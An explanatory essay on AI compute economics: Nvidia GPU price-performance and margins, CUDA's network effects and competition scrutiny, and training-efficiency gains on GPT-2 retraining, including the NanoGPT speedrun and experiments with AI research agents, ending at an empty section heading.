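In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and estimated a constant growth rate for each feature. Memory bandwidth in the table is the speed at which data moves between the memory and the processor.

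| Feature | Yearly growth per GPU | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62 percent | 41 percent |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51 percent | 31 percent |
| Memory capacity | 23 percent | 9 percent |
| Memory bandwidth | 23 percent | 8 percent |
| Price at launch | 15 percent | |
| Power consumption | 5 percent | |

The largest gains came from circuits made specifically for AI. In 2016 Nvidia's P100 generation introduced hardware for 16-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as 32-bit ones and need less space on the chip. A year later Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in a single operation. Each of the first tensor cores carried out 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, compared with one for a conventional core. Together these changes made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times as fast.

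Chips also grew larger. As they neared the largest size that lithography machines can print in one piece, Nvidia began to join separate pieces of silicon into one Blackwell processor. Smaller pieces also raise the yield, because a smaller share of them contain defects. The P100 was the first of these GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, and its fastest version moved data more than twice as fast as the best earlier model.

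Some of these gains can't be repeated. Nvidia made room for AI circuits partly by giving less chip space to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for precise simulations. The 64-bit speed of its top GPUs peaked in 2022 and has fallen since. Designers have also shortened numbers from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and they can't keep shortening them. Buyers also pay for part of the extra speed in electricity, which price-performance leaves out. Nvidia's top GPU drew about 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

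Production experience surely helped, since nobody could sell such large chips at these prices if most of them were faulty. But the evidence favours new designs as the main source of improvement. If so, chip sales make computing cheaper mainly by paying for research, and the benefit arrives with the next generation of chips instead of growing with every chip sold.

### What 4-bit numbers do to the estimate

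Multiplying speed by the number of bits, which is meant to cancel out the advantage of shorter numbers, does not do so for the newest Blackwell chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers therefore more than triples its speed, and its score after multiplying by the number of bits rises from 36,000 to 56,000.

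Epoch AI's price-performance series appears to use the higher score. With the lower one, price-performance would have risen by 66 percent from 2024 to 2025 instead of 91 percent, and computing sold would have grown 2.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Epoch AI has also estimated that newly installed computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, grew 2.7-fold that year. The match with the lower-score figure may be partly luck, because the two estimates don't count exactly the same thing.

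The value of the 4-bit speed depends on the task. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave formats shorter than 16 bits out of their growth rates. They argue that mixing formats inflates the rate of progress, because shorter formats can be used for less and can't keep getting shorter. They find that 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew 41 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's 45 percent before adjustment for inflation, even though their figure covers 18 years and gives a rarely sold GPU as much weight as a popular one. An older estimate, which appears in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), had performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, or growing about 32 percent a year.

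### Seller margins

Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, according to the company's results. With a margin that high, how much a change in cost affects the price depends heavily on Nvidia's pricing decisions. Suppose Nvidia makes a chip for $25 and sells it for $100, and then production costs fall by 10 percent. If Nvidia keeps its percentage margin, the price also falls by 10 percent, and the coupling strength from cost to price is 1. If it passes on only the $2.50 it saved, the price falls by 2.5 percent and the strength is 0.25. If it keeps the price at $100, the strength is 0.

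Google and Amazon avoid most of this margin by designing chips for their own data centres. They pay their manufacturing partners the cost of production plus a smaller margin. According to January 2026 data from Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e costs about $4,060 and Amazon's Trainium2 costs $4,000, compared with a price of $25,000 for an H100. The TPU v6e has 93 percent of the H100's peak performance and Trainium2 has 67 percent, so they offer 5.7 and 4.2 times as much performance per dollar.

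Most of that advantage comes from Nvidia's margin. A 75 percent margin implies that an H100 costs roughly a quarter of its price to produce, or $6,250. At that price, the TPU v6e would offer only 1.4 times as much performance per dollar, and Trainium2 would be about level. The comparison is rough because the margin covers everything Nvidia sells and may be different for the H100. Even so, Google's and Amazon's chips are unlikely to be four to six times cheaper to produce for the same performance.

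The different kinds of price also distort the average. In 2025 the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for 7 percent of the spending in Epoch AI's series and 18 percent of the computing. If Google makes more of its own chips and buys fewer from Nvidia, measured price-performance rises even when no chip has improved. This effect may soon grow. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65 percent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google and Broadcom have also begun to sell TPUs to other companies, which will presumably pay more than Google does.

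A high margin makes computing expensive, but only a rising margin slows the improvement in price-performance. Nvidia's gross margin was 73.4 percent in the quarter to October 2025 and rose only 1.4 points over the following year. That increase raised its prices relative to costs by about 6 percent, which is small compared with the gains from Blackwell. Buyers therefore seem to have received most of the improvement over a whole generation of chips, though at prices far above cost.

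### Prices in late 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, before the memory shortage pushed up the price of AI servers. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that server assemblers told large customers in August to expect price increases from early 2027, in many cases of more than 15 percent. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November some server makers were raising prices by up to 45 percent, months after customers had signed contracts. At the average rate of progress since 2023, a 15 percent rise in the price of the same computing cancels about four months of improvement, and a 45 percent rise cancels about eleven.

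Stanciuc also writes that Nvidia is not absorbing the cost of memory, despite its high margin. Yet Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent by the quarter ending in January 2027. It made this forecast in August, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신*, and repeated it in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

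Nvidia's margin can fall even if it passes on the full increase in memory costs. If memory adds $5 to the cost of the $100 chip in the example above, and Nvidia raises the price by $5, it still earns $75 per chip, but its margin falls from 75 to 71.4 percent. The forecast margin is therefore what one would expect if Nvidia raised prices only enough to cover the extra cost. Nvidia expects further price increases to bring the margin back to between 72 and 73 percent in the following financial year.

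Renting has become more expensive too. Stanciuc reports that Amazon Web Services raised its GPU prices by 20 percent. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent from October 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Epoch AI argued that a computing shortage was probably near, especially for AI agents, which have to keep long records of their work in memory.

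Rental prices are hard to compare because the available measures disagree. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The 29 percent gap is larger than the increases at Amazon or Nebius, so an analyst who switched from the index to advertised rates could mistake the difference for a price rise.

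Even the lower figure is high for a chip that first sold in 2022. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in its typical 2025 purchase price of $26,000 in about 13 months, though the owner also has to pay for electricity and the rest of the server. Newer chips that offer more computing per dollar would normally push down the rent on older ones, but they can't while they are in short supply.

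### What peak specifications leave out

Peak speed is the rate at which a chip could calculate if it never had to wait for data. When a chip runs a model to write text, it often does have to wait, because it must read much of the model from memory to produce each token. If it has to read 100 gigabytes for each token and its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, it can write at most 40 tokens a second for a single user, no matter how fast it calculates. Serving many users at once increases total output, because the chip can read a piece of the model once and use it for all of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

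This limit has become more important because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth grew by 32.5 percent a year, or roughly 17-fold over a decade. For a buyer whose work depends on bandwidth, performance per dollar would have improved by about 8 percent a year, not 41 percent.

Peak speed can also understate progress. To measure how much work chips can do in practice, Epoch AI created an index that includes memory and the connections between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Benchmarks that run real models measure performance more directly. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes one that compares accelerators on ordinary requests and on long coding tasks in which an agent takes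 many turns. Such benchmarks also capture software improvements, which can make a chip faster years after its specifications are published.

Rental prices suggest that customers don't pay in proportion to peak speed. In late November 2026 the B300 rented for $10.85 an hour and the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B300 has about 40 percent more memory and a much higher 4-bit speed but cost only 14 percent more. A week earlier, the price difference had been about 27 percent, so no single reading is reliable.

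Sales of AMD's MI300X, a rival to the H100, are stronger evidence. According to Epoch AI's January 2026 data, the MI300X had 1.3 times the H100's peak performance at half the price, so it offered 2.6 times as much performance per dollar. Yet customers bought only about 210,000 MI300Xs in the first three quarters of 2024, compared with almost 2 million H100s and H200s. Supply may explain part of the difference, but many buyers evidently valued things that a specification sheet doesn't list, including the software already written for Nvidia's chips.

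## Nvidia's CUDA: how a chip platform recruits developers

Most of the software for Nvidia's accelerators depends on CUDA, a programming system that Nvidia introduced in 2006 and released to the public the following year. It is free, but it runs only on Nvidia's chips. A company may have to rewrite part of its software before it can use a rival's chip, so a lower price does not always persuade it to switch.

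CUDA gives Nvidia an indirect network effect. Programmers have a reason to write software for a chip that many people own, and that software makes the chip more useful to the next buyer. Telephones have a direct network effect, because each new subscriber is one more person to call.

### How CUDA works

A GPU is fast only when the programmer splits the work into thousands of pieces that can run at once. Before CUDA, scientists who wanted to use a graphics chip for physics had to write their calculation as instructions for drawing an image. With CUDA, they write a short function, called a kernel, in a version of the C language. To add two lists of a million numbers, they write a kernel that adds one pair, and the chip runs it once for each pair.

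Making a kernel fast is harder than translating it. The programmer has to decide which data to keep in the small, fast memory next to the cores and in what order to fetch the rest. The best choices differ from chip to chip, so a kernel tuned for an Nvidia GPU may run slowly on an AMD one even if it is translated correctly.

Most people who build AI models describe them in a framework such as PyTorch and never write a kernel themselves. The framework calls ready-made kernels from libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN. When an engineer speeds up one of those kernels, everyone who uses the framework benefits.

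Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) describes the resulting cycle as a flywheel. CUDA attracts developers, whose new algorithms open new markets for the chips. Sales in those markets enlarge the installed base, which attracts more developers. Newer Nvidia chips also run older CUDA programs, so the software keeps much of its value from one chip generation to the next, unlike most experience in making memory chips.

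### Expectations and compatibility

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, explained why such a market can end up with one dominant seller. Hardware lasts for years, so buyers care how many other people will use it in future, and they have to guess. In the model, a buyer will pay up to

$$r+v(y^e)$$

where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v is the extra value of a network with an expected size of y. Firms then decide how much to sell, and the price of firm i's product is

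$$p_i=A+v(y_i^e)-z$$

Here A is the highest r of any buyer and z is the total number of units all firms sell. Katz and Shapiro set production costs at zero for simplicity, so the whole price is margin. They consider only outcomes in which the buyers' guesses prove right.

Suppose there are two firms and A is 10. A network is worth 11 to each user when it has 7 users, 14 when it has 12, and 15.5 when it has 17. The model then allows these outcomes:

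| Situation | Users of each platform | Value of the network | Price | Network value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, buyers expect one winner | 12 and 0 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect a tie | 7 and 7 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Compatible | 8.5 and 8.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

In the first two rows, the products are identical and only buyers' expectations differ. If buyers expect the second firm to have no users, it can sell only at a price below zero, so it stays out and the expectation comes true.

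The winner in the first row earns 12 × 12, or 144. It would earn about 72 if the platforms were compatible, even though the market would have 17 users instead of 12. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility and firms with small ones tend to want it. Nvidia and AMD fit this pattern. Nvidia restricts CUDA to its own chips, while AMD's rival system, ROCm, includes tools for converting CUDA programs.

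The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that many supposed network externalities aren't externalities, because ownership and contracts can internalize the effects. Nvidia owns CUDA and profits when its network grows, so it has a reason to spend heavily on software that it gives away, but its ownership doesn't make it easier for customers to leave.

### Two sides of a platform

Nvidia has to attract both programmers and chip buyers, and each group waits for the other. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, call this the chicken-and-egg problem. Platforms often solve it by charging one side little or nothing and earning their money from the other. Console makers sell consoles cheaply and collect royalties from game developers, while makers of PC operating systems support developers and charge users. In *Two-Sided Markets* (2005), Rochet and Tirole define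 a market as two-sided if it matters how the platform divides its charges between the sides, not just how much it charges in total.

Nvidia follows the operating-system model. It had a head start because CUDA ran on graphics cards that people were already buying for video games, so programmers could reach many users before there was much CUDA software to attract them.

Rochet and Tirole also point out that better development tools both attract programmers and lead them to spend less time on rival platforms. Conversely, when one side of the market uses several platforms at once (multi-homing), the platforms compete harder on price for the other side. If AI developers could easily write software for several makes of chip, Nvidia should therefore come under pressure to lower its prices.

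### Tipping and switching costs

Tipping is the process by which a small lead in such a market grows into dominance. For example, two chips might have the same speed and price, and each percentage point of market share might attract enough software to make a chip worth $100 more to its buyer. At 50 percent each, neither chip has an advantage. If one reaches 55 percent, it is worth $1,000 more than the other, so new buyers choose it and the gap widens. At 80 percent the gap is $6,000, and the rival has to be that much cheaper to win a new customer.

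Existing customers are even harder to win because they would have to rewrite their software. If rewriting it costs $3,000 per chip, the rival has to charge $9,000 less.

Real markets don't have to tip completely. Buyers have different needs, and a rival that already has the most important libraries loses little by lacking the rest. The v in Katz and Shapiro's model also flattens as a network grows.

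### Recruitment since 2007

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition, and deep-learning researchers quickly adopted the same chips. Nvidia released its cuDNN library in 2014, Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch soon afterwards. Both frameworks supported Nvidia GPUs from the start. When a researcher published a model in one of them, anyone with an Nvidia card could run it at once, while owners of other chips had to port it first.

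Developers also influenced the design of the chips. Nvidia's 16-bit hardware of 2016 and tensor cores of 2017 served deep learning, a use that researchers had found for graphics processors.

The number of developers Nvidia has recruited depends on who is counted. Nvidia's *Business*, part of its 2026 annual filing, puts the number at over 7.5 million worldwide, but this includes users of Nvidia's other software tools. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026) quotes a *Forbes* figure of over 4 million for CUDA itself. CUDA had almost no developers in 2007, so it has gained an average of roughly 200,000 a year. This average doesn't show whether recruitment sped up after AlexNet. Neither total separates the specialists who write kernels from the much larger group who only use a framework, even though kernel writers have far more to rewrite if they change chips.

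### What competition authorities have found

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined this dependence in *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024). It found that CUDA was the most widely used software environment of its kind in generative AI. One organisation it consulted described the use of AMD's ROCm as very marginal, and expected the maturity and community size of such ecosystems to create inertia. The authority also noted that the largest technology companies were better placed than others because they could negotiate with Nvidia, design their own accelerators and start building alternatives to CUDA. France's note for the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) described this picture of the sector as still valid.

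The opinion is a market study and does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. A separate French case began with a raid on Nvidia's offices in September 2023, according to The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. In July 2026 investigators still had to decide whether to issue formal objections or close the case, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*.

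The US Justice Department has also been investigating Nvidia's broader practices for years, according to Hess (2026) in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. It is now reviewing Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. Officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. In Rochet and Tirole's terms, Nvidia would own a second place where developers gather.

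### Who can afford to leave

The cost of rewriting software depends mostly on the software, not on the number of chips that run it. A company gains by switching if the number of chips N, times the saving s on each chip, is greater than the cost F of the rewrite:

$$N>\frac{F}{s}$$

Suppose a company spends $50 million rewriting its CUDA software for a rival chip, and each chip saves it $12,500, about half the price of an H100. The company breaks even at 4,000 chips. It would lose $37.5 million with 1,000 chips and gain $1.2 billion with 100,000.

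Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to companies far above any such threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, thanks to its own TPUs. But these companies rent much of their capacity to customers, many of whom have CUDA software and want Nvidia chips to run it on, so the owners' ability to switch chips is of limited use in that part of the business. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon still spend most of their investment budgets on Nvidia products, and demand from these customers may help explain why.

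The clearest movement away from Nvidia is in TPUs, which don't run CUDA. In the third quarter of 2026, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of all AI chips sold has recently grown by about 26 percent a quarter. A single quarter may not reflect a trend, especially when a new chip model arrives.

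虎嗅网 also reports that Anthropic, an outside buyer of TPUs, has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for non-Nvidia chips, and that OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* (Liang, 2026) describes a plan for AI infrastructure that does not depend on CUDA. Such a commitment may also change what other buyers expect. The IBM PC, for example, overcame an established rival partly because buyers trusted IBM's reputation and expected the PC to succeed, according to Living Economics' summary of a later article by Katz and Shapiro.

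AMD's sales don't yet show that kind of change. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion in a quarter, but this includes ordinary server processors. Nvidia's total revenue also doubled in the year to October 2026, to $115.8 billion a quarter, so AMD hasn't clearly gained ground. The hardware gap alone can't explain why. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the best AMD and Intel GPUs have come closer to Nvidia's in performance, though not by enough to cause a major shift in the market. Price can't explain it either, since AMD's MI300X was cheaper but sold weakly in 2024.

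Estimates of Nvidia's lead depend on the measure used. 虎嗅网 puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90 percent. Measures based on revenue understate the use of Google's and Amazon's own chips, because the two companies obtain them at close to cost.

### Portable software and AI-written kernels

Smaller companies can leave CUDA only if switching takes less work. Frameworks have already removed part of that work, since a model written with PyTorch's standard operations can run on chips from several makers. The custom kernels that researchers add for speed are harder to move. Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write a kernel in Python-like syntax, and a compiler turns it into code for Nvidia or AMD chips. The kernel may still need tuning for each chip.

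Running a finished model (inference) is also easier for chip developers to target than research, because the same few kernels account for most of the computation. About 150 companies are developing more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Jon Peddie Research figures cited by 虎嗅网, and many of them are targeting inference.

AI systems that write code could lower the cost further. They are well suited to translating kernels, because a program can run the old and new versions on the same data and compare their answers and speed. If AI cut the $50 million rewrite in the example to $5 million, the break-even point would fall from 4,000 chips to 400. OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to reduce its serving costs is evidence that models can improve this kind of software. It is weaker evidence that they will lead customers to switch, because the same ability can also make CUDA software faster and give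 customers another reason to stay.

Nvidia's gross margin was still high in October 2026, which suggests that portable software had not yet made it easy for developers to use several chip platforms. ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?* (2026) relays a Motley Fool investment article that describes CUDA's advantage as fading. The shortage of computing may be keeping the margin high despite such a change, so the margin will be a better test when supply catches up.

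### Faster adoption and higher prices

Through the network effect, more installed chips lead to more software, which makes each chip more useful. But a seller whose customers can't easily leave can also charge more, so a given budget buys fewer chips. In the Katz and Shapiro example, moving from a tie to a single winner raises the value of the network by 3 and the price by 5, which leaves each buyer 2 worse off. If the value of the network kept rising steeply with its size, buyers could be better off with a single winner despite the higher price.

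Nvidia's margin is about 20 percentage points above that of its nearest competitor, according to 虎嗅网. A chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100 at a margin of 75 percent and for about $56 at 55 percent. At the lower price, the same budget would pay for 1.8 times as many chips, if factories could make them. CUDA can't account for the whole difference in margin, because Nvidia also has faster chips, its own networking equipment and secure access to manufacturing capacity.

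Nvidia uses some of its margin to make better products for its customers. More than half of its engineers work on software, and it has spent $76.7 billion on research and development since its founding. Its operating income in the 2026 financial year alone was $130 billion, after deducting that year's research spending.

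## Retraining GPT-2: seven years of efficiency gains on a fixed target

Better chips make computation cheaper, while training efficiency determines how much computation a model needs. The cleanest way to measure it is to pick an old model, note its error on a test, and record how little computation later researchers need to match that error. Comparing each year's best models is less informative, because a new model usually benefits from both more computation and better methods.

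In 2020, Hernandez and Brown applied the fixed-target approach to image recognition and found that matching the 2012 network AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations by 2019. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 per year, the seventh root of 44. For language, the usual target is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and hobbyists can now retrain in minutes.

### What fell 700-fold

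Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out as

$$700^{1/7}\approx 2.5\ \text{per year}$$

This is a fall in training time, although researchers often describe it as a fall in computation. The number appears to come from Parker Whitfill. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes Whitfill's estimate as a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware. Training gets faster when it needs fewer operations or when the same chip performs more operations per second. The number of operations fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Better use of the hardware would have to account for the remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26.

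In a second analysis, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach agrees about the gain from operations but puts the gain from hardware use at about 2.25-fold from 2019 to 2024 and 1.1-fold since then. This makes the total gain in cost, leaving aside cheaper chips, about 75-fold instead of 707-fold. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of starting point. Software that uses 32-bit numbers leaves a modern chip's fast 16-bit circuits idle, so a comparison starting there will show a large gain. Gundlach also warns that the underlying prices and training details could be off by a factor of four.

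A third figure is close to the 700-fold gain, but it measures cost, which also falls when computing gets cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes the calculation, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy beat its score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, again about 2.5-fold a year. But by Gundlach's estimate, a dollar already bought about ten times as many operations in 2024 as in 2019. Excluding that gain leaves a fall of about 60-fold, much closer to 75 than to 707.

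The best estimate for training efficiency in the strict sense is therefore a 1.6- to 1.7-fold gain a year. Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate for images over the previous seven years, though results from two different tasks are weak evidence for a constant rate.

This rate excludes gains from better training data. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, using fewer than 10 billion tokens, while OpenAI probably used about 100 billion. Gundlach calculates that efficiency rose about 2.2-fold a year if that whole saving is counted. However, much of the saving may have come from more efficient use of data rather than higher-quality data, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times.

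### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed record of these gains is a public contest to retrain the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million adjustable numbers, or weights. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the rules as they stood in early 2025. Contestants have eight H100 GPUs and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out sample of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 3.28 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens:

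$$e^{3.28}\approx 27$$

Contestants may change almost anything except the text. Loss varies from run to run, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1 percent probability that the result is due to luck.

| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's starting version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better encoding of word order, tuned learning rate |
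| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon optimiser |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several known changes to the architecture |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 minutes | More connections that skip layers |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | FlexAttention |
| 16 January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Mixed long and short attention windows |
| March 2026 | 1.4 minutes | Many small changes |

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes in its weights. Ordinary updates tend to be large in a few directions and small in the rest. The Muon optimiser evens them out, which takes less than 2 percent extra time and reduces the number of examples the model needs by about a third.

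The largest architectural change, in mid-October 2024, cut training time by 32 percent. It combined techniques that other researchers had published, such as rescaling the numbers a model uses to decide which earlier tokens matter. FlexAttention, a newly released software tool, saved another 30 percent by letting the model process much longer stretches of text without comparing every token with every other.

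Number formats and chip-level code brought smaller gains. Storing intermediate results as 16-bit numbers saved 5 percent, and an 8-bit format for the final layer was one of several changes that together saved 8 percent. Splitting Muon's calculations among the eight GPUs saved 14 percent, and a newer version of PyTorch saved 8 percent.

The contest fixes the training text but lets entrants choose how much of it to use. The starting version needed 10 billion tokens, and the three-minute version needed 0.73 billion. Tokens fell 14-fold while time fell 15-fold, which suggests that nearly all the gain came from doing less computation. Gundlach reached the same conclusion by having AI models estimate the number of operations behind each record. More efficient use of the hardware contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup, probably because Karpathy's starting code was already well optimised.

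If the 1.1 figure is right, it must be a net gain, because the gains from the 16-bit format, the sharing of Muon's work and the PyTorch upgrade alone multiply to 1.33. Other changes may have used the chips less efficiently, as Muon did until contestants spread its work across them, or the estimates of operations may be too rough to show a difference of this size.

### Smaller records, but not rarer

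The first 19 improvements took less than eight months and cut training time by an average of 13 percent each. The next 57 took 14 months and averaged 1.3 percent. Each gain was about a tenth as large, but gains came more often, about four a month instead of two or three. The pace was uneven. According to the post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

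The early pace is a poor measure of the speed of research, because contestants were mostly catching up with existing work. METR classified the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, Muon, compared with a third of the later records.

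In a later study, METR (2026) estimated how much human work these improvements took. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records that together saved 9.8 percent. METR then had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, and scaled the estimates up because they were too low for those six. At $150 an hour, a 1 percent gain cost roughly $200 until January 2025 and $2,500 afterwards.

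Since then the cost has stayed surprisingly flat. A standard model of research writes the growth rate of efficiency A as

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=R\,A^{-\beta}$$

where R is research effort and β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. Training time halved from 3 to 1.5 minutes and the next 1 percent cost about the same as before, so β is close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider one.

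The same figures give a rough coupling strength from research to efficiency of about 0.5 (ln 2.3 / ln 5). Cumulative spending on labour rose fivefold, from about $50,000 to $250,000, while efficiency rose 2.3-fold. The true strength could be higher, because the spending figures leave out the research behind imported ideas and total effort may have grown much less than fivefold.

### AI agents in the contest

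In mid-2025, AI models struggled to reproduce records that people had already set, even with detailed hints. By March 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged the ideas behind all four shallow or moderate, though one agent found that the program was not applying one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that the company's AI system had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. At METR's rate, a person would have needed about 44 hours of work for the same gain.

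Records omit failed attempts and computing costs, so on their own they can't show whether agents are good value. METR therefore proposed measuring an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and human researchers are better value above it.

METR started six models from the March 2026 record, giving each agent 32 H100s for up to five days and $10,000. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs. METR then repeated the agents' best solutions many times and found that all the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent. Spending $10,000 on human labour would have produced a gain of about 4 percent.

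The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve a 1 percent gain for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would shrink to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would grow to $14,400. The agents' gains were small, which is firmer evidence than the horizon. METR acknowledges that the agents' computing setup was wasteful, but a cheaper one would probably not have raised the maximum gain.

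### Low and high apples

Why not run an agent twice and get twice the gain? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents work faster but reach only the low ones. If λ is the share of apples within an agent's reach, x is spending, and r is the rate at which spending finds apples, with H for humans and A for agents, then

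$$\text{apples remaining}=\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

Suppose agents can reach 30 percent of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (r is 1 per $1,000 for agents and 0.1 per $1,000 for people).

| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19 percent | 10 percent |
| $2,000 | 26 percent | 18 percent |
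| $5,000 | 30 percent | 39 percent |
| $10,000 | 30 percent | 63 percent |

The agent and people find equal numbers of apples when about $3,400 is spent on either, and this amount is the agent's expenditure horizon. It is better to switch from the agent to people sooner, after about $1,350, when an additional dollar spent on people starts to yield more apples than one spent on the agent. A second agent of the same kind would find few additional apples.

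In this model, each new generation of agents gives progress a one-time push, after which people continue at their old rate. Progress speeds up for good only if new agents keep finding improvements that earlier ones could not. Karpathy's experience fits the idea that agents find the easy improvements. His agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11 percent. He called the gains real but not groundbreaking.

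METR's results fit the model less well. The weakest agents levelled off early, as the model predicts, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still improving after thousands of dollars of spending, though each similar gain required spending to double.

More recent agents also perform much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, without internet access, in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimiser. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record of 2,600, while Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent and GPT-5.5 only 8 percent. Fable 5's progress slowed but continued, with 280 steps saved on the first day and about as many again over the following week.

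Even so, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully and retested failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an earlier experiment, had tested novelty directly. Over about 10,000 training runs, agents that could draw on published ideas beat the human record of the time, 2,990 steps, by 60 steps, but they could not improve on the baseline when they had to propose genuinely new ideas.

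### Tuning to the test

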